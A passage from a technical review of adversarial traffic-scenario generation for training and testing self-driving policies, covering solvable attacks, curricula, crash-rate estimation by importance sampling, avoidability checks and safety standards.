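The first term is how much the gap shrinks before braking starts, and the second is how much it shrinks while the ego vehicle slows to 10 m/s. Braking can therefore solve a cut-in with a 6-metre gap, with 1.4 metres to spare, but not one with a 4-metre gap.

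The limit depends on the road, the driver and what the other car does next:

| Conditions | Gap needed when braking |
|---|---|
| As above | 4.6 metres |
| No reaction delay | 2.1 metres |
| Slippery road, braking at 3 m/s² | 6.7 metres |
| The other car also brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops | 17.9 metres |

A solvability check has to cover the attacker's whole path, because a 6-metre cut-in that is solvable at first becomes unsolvable if the attacker then brakes hard.

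A policy can learn even from an unavoidable crash if the reward reflects the crash's severity. With a 4-metre gap, braking reduces the impact speed from 5 m/s to 2.6 m/s. A fixed crash penalty is the same at both speeds, but a penalty that grows with impact speed would still train the policy to brake.

### Possible, plausible and solvable

A useful attack has to meet three separate requirements. The other car's movement must be physically possible, a human driver might plausibly make it, and the ego vehicle must have a safe response. A scenario can meet some of these requirements and fail others:

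| What the other car does | Physically possible | Plausible | Solvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps 3 metres sideways in a tenth of a second, 100 metres ahead | No | No | Yes |
| Weaves across three lanes for no reason, 100 metres ahead | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cuts in 4 metres ahead | Yes | Yes | Not by braking |
| Cuts in 6 metres ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Vehicle models, such as the bicycle model in KING, keep the simulated vehicles' motion physically feasible. Ensuring that they behave plausibly is harder. CAT starts from predictions of ordinary traffic but then favours trajectories that lead to collisions, which can make the behaviour less plausible.

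SEAL's reactive attacker is meant to be more plausible because it combines short manoeuvres, called skills. Stoler and colleagues cut simulated drives into pieces of ten time steps and trained a network to compress each piece into a short code. A second network learned which skills occur in harmless driving, and a third learned which ones occur just before a collision. During an attack, the third network proposes a skill that suits the current traffic. The attacker carries it out and then chooses another.

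The skills that Stoler and colleagues call human-like reflect the mistakes of the simulator's built-in rule-based driver more than those of people, because that driver controlled every car in the simulated drives. SEAL also doesn't check whether the ego vehicle can escape. An attacker that reacts may make a scene harder to solve, because it can follow the ego vehicle's evasive manoeuvre.

Real crashes are more direct evidence of how people drive in dangerous situations. In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with about 1,000 surveillance videos of accidents and used image-recognition software to estimate how each vehicle moved. They removed unclear videos, unavoidable collisions and clips that started too late, which left about 144 crashes involving 385 road users. They then labelled each road user's manoeuvres as safe, neutral or unsafe, depending on whether the manoeuvres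 made the situation better or worse.

These examples are too few to train a network from scratch, so RCG first learns from everyday driving. A program scores how dangerous each driver's actual path was and how dangerous it would have been to continue in the same lane at constant speed. The behaviour counts as safe if the actual path was clearly less dangerous, and as unsafe if it was clearly more dangerous. The network learns to group similar behaviours, then adjusts these groups using the real crashes. An attack generator can then favour paths that resemble real unsafe driving.

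The researchers added this selection rule to two earlier generators. Policies that trained on the resulting attacks had success rates 9.2% higher on average across seven test settings. Removing unavoidable collisions from the crash data makes solvable attacks more likely but doesn't guarantee them. For example, a late lane change that a driver could have avoided in the original video may be impossible to avoid on a narrower road.

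FREA, a method that Chen, Lei and colleagues proposed in 2024, addresses solvability more directly. According to Mei and colleagues, it restricts the attacker to an estimated feasible region. In the braking example, such a region would contain every combination of gap $g$ and closing speed $v$ that satisfies

$$g \ge v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The attacker could cut in with a 6-metre gap but not a 4-metre one. It would then have to stay inside the region, which rules out sudden braking. In real traffic, the region also depends on the road layout, other vehicles and possible swerves, so no such simple formula exists and the region has to be estimated. An estimate that is too generous allows unsolvable attacks, and one that is too strict excludes useful ones.

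### Teaching the generator to leave a way out

AlignADV, which appeared in June 2026, trains the attack generator itself to prefer solvable paths. The preparation takes place before the driving policy starts to learn:

1. Let DenseTNT, the prediction network in CAT, propose 32 paths for the attacker in each recorded scene.
2. For each path, run the scene with a rule-based expert driving the ego vehicle.
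3. Label the path solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route.
4. Pair solvable paths with unsolvable ones from the same scene. Skip scenes in which every path is solvable. If none is, prefer paths on which the expert gets further by more than 2% of the route.
5. Fine-tune the generator so that the preferred path in each pair becomes more likely.

Line 5 uses ADV-0's preference loss with the same factor of 0.05, but it favours the path that lets the expert avoid a collision over the more damaging one. The attacker then uses CAT's collision score to choose among the new proposals, so the attacks still target the policy's weaknesses.

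Mei and colleagues used 480 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Fine-tuning reduced the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20, raising the solvable share from 96.05% to 99.87%. The paths remained dangerous, with an average minimum time to collision of about 0.58 seconds both before and after fine-tuning. They also remained varied, with the average distance between paths in the same scene falling only from 2.77 to 2.71 metres.

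The counts match 32 paths for each of the 480 scenes, so they probably cover every proposal, including those in scenes used for fine-tuning. But the attacker selects the proposals most likely to cause a crash, so unsolvable paths were probably more common among the attacks used to train policies than among all proposals.

### Is a rule-based expert a fair test?

The expert's success proves that a safe response exists, but the policy may be unable to find it. The expert reads the exact future positions of all other vehicles from the simulator, so it can start braking before a car cuts in. It also has no reaction delay. In the earlier example, removing the delay reduces the necessary gap from 4.6 to 2.1 metres, so this expert would easily handle the 4-metre cut-in. Some scenarios labelled solvable may therefore be impossible for a policy that can't see the future.

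The expert can also fail in solvable scenarios, because it has only two emergency responses. It brakes for threats from the front or side, and it accelerates when a car approaches quickly from behind and the road ahead is clear. It steers along the lane and has no rule for swerving.

Swerving matters most at high closing speeds. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a stationary car at 15 m/s. With the same reaction time and braking as before, it needs 26.3 metres to stop. If it can accelerate sideways at 6 m/s² into an empty lane, it moves over by 2 metres in 0.82 seconds, so the swerve needs only 19.8 metres, including the reaction time. In the real crashes that Stoler and colleagues labelled for RCG, 86 of the 234 safe manoeuvres were swerves. A generator that learns from an expert that cannot swerve may avoid the scenes in which a policy could learn to do so.

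The 85% threshold adds another source of error. If the right response is to stop and wait, the expert may avoid the crash but not get far enough, and the path then counts as unsolvable.

The rule-based expert is therefore useful as a filter that takes little compute, but it isn't a fair test of solvability. The 99.87% figure measures how often this expert succeeds, and the same expert supplied the training labels. A better check would use two drivers. One would have a realistic reaction time and no knowledge of the future, and scenarios it solves are suitable for training. The other would know the future and search over braking and steering, and scenarios it can't solve can be discarded. A person could review a sample of the cases in between. Mei and colleagues suggest replacing the single expert with several more advanced ones.

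### Predicting where the policy will fail

A solvable scenario can still be a waste of time if the policy already handles it. AlignADV therefore predicts how likely the current policy is to succeed in each scene and trains more on scenes where the prediction is low. The predictor uses three kinds of information:

- The policy's steering and acceleration in 149 fixed test situations, which Mei and colleagues call its behavioural fingerprint.
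- The actions the current policy would choose in 20 situations from an earlier drive through the scene.
- Estimates of how well those actions would turn out, from the current policy's value functions and those of two expert policies trained in advance.

The predictor was correct in 72.9% of cases. It was more reliable for the tenth of cases it rated most likely to fail, 88.5% of which ended in failure. A simpler method that used only the lowest value estimate reached 79.6% on the same measure.

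Removing the fingerprint lowered overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points and accuracy on the most likely failures from 88.5% to 87.4%, so a first version of a similar system could leave it out.

AlignADV samples each scene with probability proportional to $1-\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the predicted probability of success in that scene. A scene with a predicted success rate of 40% therefore appears six times as often as one with 90%. AlignADV updates the predictions every 25,000 simulation steps.

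This rule gives the most weight to scenes in which the policy always fails, including any that are unsolvable, so it is safe only after a good solvability check. A weight of $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ would be more cautious, because it is highest when success and failure are equally likely and zero for scenes the policy always or never solves. However, it would also neglect solvable scenes that the policy hasn't yet started to learn.

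### Results for AlignADV

Mei and colleagues trained policies with TD3 on 382 scenes and tested them on the other 98. The table gives crash rates with standard deviations over several training runs:

| Training | Crash rate, normal traffic | Crash rate, adversarial traffic | Route completed, normal traffic | Steps to a crash rate below 16% in normal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 18.65% ± 2.70 | 40.31% ± 1.49 | 73.69% | Not reached |
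| CAT attacks | 15.95% ± 1.30 | 35.77% ± 1.95 | 75.73% | 950,002 |
| Solvable attacks, random sampling | 14.79% ± 2.57 | 33.27% ± 1.34 | 77.84% | 692,842 |
| Solvable attacks, predicted success | 11.80% ± 1.78 | 31.37% ± 3.51 | 79.30% | 564,274 |

The third row tests the effect of solvability on its own. In normal traffic, the crash rate was 1.2 points lower than CAT's, a difference smaller than either method's standard deviation. In adversarial traffic, it was 2.5 points lower. Solvable attacks probably help, but the evidence is modest.

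CAT's attacks also do not appear to have made the policy over-cautious, since policies trained on them completed more of the route than policies trained on recorded traffic. One likely reason is that few of the attacks were unsolvable. A generator that produces many more unsolvable attacks could do more harm.

Predicting success helped more in normal traffic, where it lowered the crash rate by a further 3 percentage points. Two simpler ways of choosing scenes did no better than random sampling. A fixed ranking by complexity and risk gave a crash rate of 14.70%, and sampling by the policy's past results gave 14.85%. The fixed ranking also lowered route completion to 74.47%.

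AlignADV needed 40.6% fewer steps than CAT to bring the crash rate below 16% in normal traffic, and 30.9% fewer to bring it below 36% in adversarial traffic. The first figure depends heavily on the threshold, because CAT's final crash rate in normal traffic was 15.95%. CAT would never have reached a slightly lower threshold, and with a higher one the difference might have been smaller.

The saving also excludes the computation used for preparation. Testing 32 paths in each of the 382 training scenes takes 12,224 drives, or up to 978,000 simulation steps, while the saving is about 386,000 steps. The expert's drives take less computation than training drives because they involve no learning, but the predictor also requires its own simulated drives and two trained expert policies. AlignADV therefore saves computation mainly when a team reuses the generator and predictor for many training runs.

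### Mixing ordinary and adversarial scenes

A curriculum is a plan for which scenes the policy trains on and when. A typical one starts with ordinary traffic, so that the policy learns to steer and keep its speed, and then adds attacks. AlignADV generates a new attack with probability

$$\min\left(0.9,\; 1.8\,\frac{t}{T}\right)$$

where $t$ is the number of steps so far and $T$ is one million. The probability is 18% after 100,000 steps, 45% after 250,000, and 90% from the halfway point onwards.

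Those percentages understate how often the policy faces an attack. AlignADV also stores up to five adversarial versions of each scene, and it may use one of these when it doesn't generate a new one. Once the store is full, an even draw from the original scene and its five adversarial versions would pick the original one time in six. Late in training, when AlignADV generates no new version for about 10% of drives, ordinary traffic would therefore make up less than 2% of all drives. The sampling weights probably lower this share further, because ordinary scenes are easier.

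Performance in normal traffic didn't suffer in these tests, but the attacked scenes still contain ordinary roads and many ordinary vehicles. Training on less realistic attacks may require mixing in more ordinary driving. In the KING experiments, adding ordinary traffic to the adversarial scenarios improved the driving score but slightly increased collisions.

None of these experiments varied the mixing ratio alone, so no particular value has strong support. A cautious approach is to reserve a fixed share of drives for unaltered scenes and raise the share of attacks in steps. After each step, the team should check route completion and average speed in ordinary traffic. If both fall and the crash rate also falls, the policy is probably becoming over-cautious, and the team should then check the share of unsolvable attacks and the size of the crash penalty.

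### Letting training plans compete

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lamarck's Driving School*, question whether a curriculum should be based on difficulty. They argue that difficulty, risk and realism are only proxies for how well the policy drives after training. Their method therefore compares whole training distributions by the driving performance they produce.

A list of parameters describes each distribution, including the starting situations and the behaviour of other vehicles. All candidates start with the same policy and with parameters taken from statistics of recorded driving. In each stage, every candidate trains its own copy of the policy for a fixed number of steps. A score combining several measures of driving performance then determines which candidates survive. Each new candidate combines the parameters of two survivors, with random changes, and continues training from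 a survivor's trained policy weights. The name refers to the biologist Lamarck, who believed that offspring inherit abilities their parents acquired during life.

The most successful distributions changed from stage to stage, a pattern Ye and colleagues call "stage-wise challenge rotation". The policy built up its abilities by facing different challenges in turn. AlignADV's schedule instead raises the share of new attacks and then keeps it high.

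The full search reduced performance loss by up to 25.07% compared with the baseline. Because the search requires training many policies, Ye and colleagues also turned the pattern into a fixed training schedule, which reduced the loss by 19.13% without a new search. These percentages are based on an overall driving score, so they can't be compared directly with AlignADV's crash rates.

The selection rule makes it harder to tell which distributions were most useful, because it ranks candidates by their final score, which depends partly on the policy they inherited. If one distribution raises a policy's score from 60 to 72 and another raises a better policy's score from 70 to 74, the rule selects the second even though the first produced a larger gain. The search also evaluates each stage by its immediate result, so it can reject a distribution whose benefits would appear only later.

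To test whether the rotation matters, a team could train one policy on the stages in the published order and another on the same stages in random order. If both drive equally well, the benefit comes from the mix of scenes rather than their order.

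## Judging whether the driving policy has become safer

A single driving score, like the one Ye and colleagues used to rank their training plans, can rise because a policy drives faster or more smoothly, even if it is no safer. To test whether adversarial training has made a policy safer, a team needs several sets of test scenes, several measures, and a comparison policy given the same amount of training in ordinary traffic.

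### Four sets of test scenes

The team should set aside road scenes before training starts and use them for four tests:

1. Ordinary recorded traffic.
2. New attacks by the training adversary against the finished policy.
3. Attacks by adversaries that the policy has never met, including one trained from scratch against the finished policy.
4. Rare events from real driving logs, selected by fixed rules such as a very short time to collision.

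Ordinary traffic belongs in the test plan because many failures happen there. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, cite a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

The pattern across the four tests matters more than any one result. If crashes fall only under the training adversary's attacks, the policy has probably overfitted to that adversary. Fewer crashes under every attack count as an improvement only if route completion in ordinary traffic does not drop.

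A differently named adversary may not give the policy a new test. CAT, ADV-0 and AlignADV all start from the same prediction network, DenseTNT, so an ADV-0 policy has already trained against many of the movements that CAT produces. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* covered most of this plan in its ADV-0 experiments, with SAGE as the generator that no policy had trained against.

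The published comparisons often use about 100 test scenes, which is too few to detect small differences. Suppose one policy crashes in 18% of 100 scenes and another in 16% of 100 different scenes. The margin of error on the difference is about 10 points either way, and reducing it to 2 points takes about 2,700 scenes per policy. Running both policies on the same scenes usually narrows the margin, because differences between scenes largely cancel out. Repeating the training with new random seeds averages out random variation in training, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty from testing on few scenes.

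### Reading the measures together

A policy can do well on any single measure without driving safely:

| Measure | How an unsafe or useless policy can score well | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash rate | It stands still or crawls | Route completion and average speed |
| Route completion | It speeds through every gap | Crash rate and near misses |
| Near misses | It crashes instead, if the count leaves out crashes | Crash rate |
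| Comfort | It never brakes hard, even in an emergency | Crash rate under attack |

Near misses also need more than one definition. Two cars driving side by side 30 centimetres apart would never meet if both kept their speed and course, so this near miss shows up in the smallest distance between them but not in time to collision. For crossing paths, testers often use post-encroachment time, the delay between one road user leaving the shared area and the other reaching it. If a pedestrian steps clear at 4.0 seconds and the car arrives at 4.6 seconds, the post-encroachment time is 0.6 seconds.

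Tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, show how much a pass mark can leave out. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the system in a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility. They chose 14 basic skills, such as responding to a cut-in, and ran every test case three times. The system failed a skill if it collided even once.

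Autoware passed six of the 14 skill tests. In the cut-in test, it had no collisions but was too cautious before the conflict was over in 81% of runs. When following another car, it was in the most cautious category in every run, both while cruising and while slowing down. Such caution can cause a rear-end crash if the car brakes harder or earlier than other drivers expect. In the tests it failed, Autoware was sometimes not nearly cautious enough, and it hit pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of runs.

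The cut-in test also shows how to grade difficulty. Liu and colleagues used 11,701 recorded cut-ins to work out how hard human drivers brake. They rated each test case by the braking it required and left out trivial cases and those that no braking could solve.

A pass comes with a stated confidence level of 95%, which depends on a strong assumption. In the cut-in example in Part I, Liu and colleagues set the probability of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. The 95% therefore measures how thoroughly the cases cover the range of situations, not how often the vehicle would fail.

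### From a crash rate under attack to a crash rate on the road

A crash rate under attack depends on how often the adversary attacks, which the tester decides. Suppose a car ahead brakes sharply in one ordinary drive in 10,000, and an adversary makes it do so in half of all test drives. The table compares two invented policies:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes when the car ahead brakes sharply | 20% | 10% |
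| Crashes in all other drives | 0% | 0.01% |
| Crash rate under attack | 10% | 5% |
| Crash rate in ordinary traffic | 0.002% | 0.011% |

Policy B looks twice as safe under attack but crashes more than five times as often on the road, perhaps because it brakes without reason and other cars run into it.

Importance sampling converts results under attack into an estimate for ordinary traffic. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a drive $x$ in ordinary traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. With $c_i = 1$ if drive $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $n$ test drives is

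$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, c_i$$

The estimate gives each crash less weight the more the adversary raised its probability. In 1,000 test drives, policy A encounters sharp braking about 500 times and crashes about 100 times. Each crash has a weight of $0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002$, so the estimate is $100 \times 0.0002 / 1{,}000$, or 0.002%, which matches the true rate. Its standard error is about 10% of the true rate. Reaching the same precision in ordinary traffic would take about 5.6 million drives.

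The estimate can be badly wrong if the adversary fails to make some danger more frequent. Suppose policy A also crashes whenever another car drifts out of its lane, which happens in one drive in 100,000, and the adversary leaves that probability unchanged. The true crash rate is now 0.003%. But 99% of such tests will include no drifting car and will underestimate the rate at about 0.002%. The other 1% will include one, with a weight of 1, and will give about 0.1%, which is more than 30 times too high. The average over many tests is still correct.

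The variance of a drive's weight can also grow rapidly with the length of the drive, because the weight is the product of the weights at every time step. If each step's weight is independently 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the variance of the product is about 8 after ten steps and about 5 billion after 100. Liu and Feng note that for this reason most tests based on importance sampling have covered only short scenes with few other vehicles.

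The framework in Part I avoids most of this growth by changing one vehicle at a time, and only at critical moments. At each step, it uses a model of human driving in place of the tested vehicle to estimate how likely each movement of a nearby car is to cause a crash. The danger of a movement is its probability in ordinary traffic times this crash probability. Suppose a nearby car brakes hard with a probability of 0.09% and cuts in with a probability of 0.01%, and the model would crash in 10% of the braking cases and 50% of the cut-ins. The dangers are 0.009% and 0.005%, so an adversary that chooses movements in proportion to their danger brakes hard in 64% of its attacks and cuts in during the other 36%. The car with the highest total danger becomes the attacker, and all others drive normally.

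The formula in Part I multiplies these shares by 3,000, so the results can't be probabilities. Anyone who reimplements this should check the published code for the earlier version.

With this method, Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware would crash about once every 330 miles, compared with once every 330,000 miles for human drivers in Michigan. The test also revealed that Autoware failed to get through certain roundabouts and stopped unexpectedly. Nobody had looked for this fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it after the test.

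The estimate depends on how accurately the model represents ordinary traffic. Simulated drivers sometimes overlook a neighbouring vehicle, and the researchers adjust how often each type of mistake happens until the mix of crash types matches police records. Simulated human traffic then has 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in reality. The close match results partly from this tuning, and it doesn't show that simulated drivers react realistically to a vehicle that behaves as oddly as Autoware.

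### Dense reinforcement learning

In a 2023 study in *Nature*, Feng and colleagues trained the adversary instead of calculating its movements at each step. Their method, dense reinforcement learning, removes the harmless moments from the training data and joins the critical ones together. If only six steps of a 200-step drive are critical, the adversary learns from those six, and the reward for a crash directly reaches the decisions that caused it.

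For the track tests, the researchers ran a real automated car among simulated cars controlled by the adversary. They used Mcity's urban roads and a motorway test track at the American Center for Mobility in Ypsilanti. Such a test covers the car's driving decisions and physics, but it can't fully test the cameras, because they can't detect virtual vehicles.

Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports that the method can reduce test mileage by 99.99%, a factor of 10,000, but the figure for time and cost is 1,000 in the headline and "thousands of times" in the text. All these figures describe how quickly a test measures a crash rate, not how quickly a policy learns to drive safely, although Feng suggests that the same agents could speed up training.

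The earlier version of the method relies on a stand-in driver, and later work by Feng and other researchers found a weakness in it. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested a simple simulated driver in traffic designed around a more conservative stand-in. The estimated crash rate didn't converge to the true rate, probably because the adversary rarely created situations that were dangerous only for the tested driver. Yang and colleagues warn that such a test may underestimate the crash rate.

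Their remedy combines normal, aggressive and conservative stand-ins and adjusts the mix to the tested vehicle. The table shows how many simulated overtaking manoeuvres they needed for an equally precise crash rate, with the speed-up in brackets:

| Tested driver | Ordinary traffic | Equal mix of stand-ins | Adjusted mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard driver model | 123 million | 4.46 million (28×) | 2.78 million (44×) |
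| Same model, recalibrated | 70 million | 1.94 million (36×) | 1.52 million (46×) |
| Policy trained with PPO | 157 million | 5.74 million (27×) | 3.67 million (43×) |

These speed-ups are far below the thousands claimed for the *Nature* study. The two tasks differ, so these results don't refute that claim, but they show that a large speed-up in one setting may not carry over to another. Even these results may favour the method, because one of the three stand-ins is identical to the first tested driver.

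Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, object more generally to simulated traffic models because they may not represent real conditions. They drew their test cases from 55,920 normal 15-second segments and 90 crashes in a large American study of everyday driving. Their method selects 118 cases that include unusual situations and weights them so that together they resemble the full set. The result is a risk score relative to human drivers, where 2.5 means two and a half times the risk.

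A set of 118 cases is small enough to rebuild on a test track, and it could serve as the rare-event test in the plan above. But its crashes come from human driving, and real logs of human driving are unlikely to reveal a failure like Autoware's sudden stops in roundabouts. The set also leaves out single-vehicle crashes.

### Separating avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones

An attack that no driver could survive says little about the policy, so a fair test needs a reference driver. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, supplies one by describing how a careful and competent driver would respond. CARS, a method from May 2026, applies this standard to generated attacks. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, check each crash as follows:

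1. Record the paths of the attacker and the ego vehicle up to the crash.
2. Replay the attacker's path unchanged.
3. Let the reference driver control the ego vehicle's speed along its original path. It can brake but not steer.
4. If the reference driver avoids the collision, attribute the crash to the driving system. Otherwise, count it as unavoidable for that reference.

The main reference driver reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 6 m/s², with the braking force building up gradually. In the earlier example, where a car cuts in at 10 m/s ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 15 m/s, this driver would need a gap of about 7 metres to avoid a collision. More failures count as unavoidable when the reference driver is slower. A cut-in at 6 metres would count as unavoidable here, although a driver who reacts in half a second could avoid the collision.

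To generate the attacks, CARS scores every nearby car at each time step and picks the one most likely to create a conflict. It switches to another car only if that car ranks first for five steps in a row. A diffusion model trained on ordinary traffic proposes the attacker's movements, and reinforcement learning then makes them more dangerous.

Xiao and colleagues tested CARS and three other generators on city scenes from nuScenes. The CAT-style generator is a simple rule-based imitation of CAT. The last column gives the share of time steps in which the attacker exceeded limits on acceleration or on sudden changes in acceleration.

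| Generator | Crashes the reference driver avoids | Time steps beyond the limits |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.39% |
| CAT-style | 21.1% | 73.08% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.94% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

By this standard, more than half of the crashes from each of the other generators were unavoidable. The comparison with SafeSim is uncertain, because its percentage corresponds to only 13 of about 29 crashes. The limits in the last column are also strict, since a normal car can easily exceed the 3 m/s² limit on sideways acceleration when it swerves.

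The share of avoidable crashes depends on the reference driver. It was 79.7% under a Japanese model of a competent driver and 97.1% under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for safe distances. All three reference drivers avoided the same 73.8% of crashes, and 2.2% were avoided by none of them. In German roundabout traffic, the main reference driver avoided only 57.5%, partly because braking alone resolves fewer conflicts on curved paths.

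Xiao and colleagues describe CARS as generating crashes that are attributable by design, but the published reward function gives the attacker credit for approaching and hitting the ego vehicle whether or not the reference driver would have escaped. The high share of attributable crashes is probably due more to the choice of attacker and the traffic model. The share fell to 45.2% when they replaced the traffic model's mixture of eight possible movement patterns with a single one.

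The classification can also label a crash unavoidable when the policy caused it. The reference driver starts at the ego vehicle's speed, so if the policy approaches a junction far too fast, even the reference driver may be unable to avoid a crash. A second run with the reference driver in control from the start of the scene would catch many of these cases. An avoidable crash also isn't necessarily the policy's legal fault, since the attacker may have caused the danger by breaking a traffic rule.

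Separating avoidable from unavoidable crashes can change the measured improvement. Suppose training reduces crashes from 40 to 34 per 100 attacked drives, or by 15%. If 20 crashes were unavoidable both times, avoidable crashes fell from 20 to 14, or by 30%. A team should publish both percentages, because the one for all crashes doesn't depend on which reference driver is used to decide what was avoidable.

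### From the simulator to a real car

Simulated results may not carry over to the road, even when they are measured carefully. Liu and Feng point out that errors in modelling other drivers weaken both testing and training in simulation. A policy trained to avoid attacks from vehicles simulated with a bicycle model has not been trained on loss of tyre grip, and it may rely on behaviour that only simulated drivers show.

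Knowing the true positions of other vehicles also makes driving easier. AIM-BEV, the policy that KING retrained, works from a top-down map of the scene, whereas a real car has to find other vehicles in camera or lidar data. If perception takes an extra 0.3 seconds to recognise a cut-in and the gap is closing at 5 m/s, the car loses 1.5 metres before it can react. *Challenger* reduces this difference between simulation and real driving for end-to-end networks by rendering attacks as camera video.

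The behaviour of other traffic can distort a comparison in either direction. In log replay, a policy that has learned to slow down early can have more rear-end crashes, while simulated drivers that always give way make reckless policies look safe. Testers should use both kinds of traffic and count rear-end crashes separately.

Apparently, no one has published a test of a KING, CAT, SEAL, ADV-0 or AlignADV policy in a real car. The nearest evidence is the University of Michigan's own report of a 90% improvement at its test facility after training on crashes and near misses. Independent researchers would need to repeat that comparison and report details of the vehicle and test scenes before it could support a general claim.

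Other tests with real cars evaluated existing systems without training them further. At Mcity, Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving in two situations, one involving another vehicle and the other a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian. The car passed both at several levels of risk. They also tested a Lincoln running Autoware in adversarial traffic and found that it needed to do more to stay out of dangerous situations. They present these runs as a demonstration of their testing method and do not describe either car as a product of adversarial training.

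The virtual traffic that Feng and colleagues used would also suit a direct test of adversarial training. A team could run the policies from before and after training in the same car, against the same set of attacks on a track, without telling the safety driver which version is driving.

### Company disclosures and safety rules

Developers publish little that would show whether adversarial training works in their vehicles. In Part I, Liu and colleagues review safety documents from three companies. Waymo groups hazards by whether they arise from the system's architecture, its driving behaviour or its operation in service. Cruise's documents cover areas such as faults, crash protection and passenger safety, and Aurora bases its process on existing safety standards. Liu and colleagues found that details of the companies' test procedures are largely inaccessible.

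As described, all three documents are about how a company assesses safety, so they don't show whether its driving policy trains on generated attacks. Waymo's own figure for serious crashes doesn't show this either, because it covers the whole service and can't show how much any one training method contributed.

Safety standards focus on evidence about the vehicle:

| Standard or rule | Subject |
|---|---|
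| ISO 26262 | Dangers from faults in hardware and software |
| ISO 21448 | Dangers that arise without a fault, because the system isn't good enough for the situation |
| ISO 34502 | A framework for testing such dangers with scenarios |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Artificial intelligence in road vehicles |
| UL 4600 | Assessment of the safety case, the full argument that a vehicle is safe enough |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Automated lane keeping, judged against a careful and competent driver |

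Liu and colleagues argue that the ISO and UL standards are insufficient because they concentrate on the vehicle's functions and on predetermined scenarios. Liu and colleagues want independent testers to estimate an overall crash rate as well, and write that no systematic programme of this kind exists yet.

Regulation No. 157 offers the clearest standard for judging a generated attack, and it applies to the finished system however the developer trained it. But its reference driver only brakes, and the regulation covers only lane keeping. Xiao and colleagues note that tests with pedestrians and cyclists will need different rules for which movements are possible and who is responsible.
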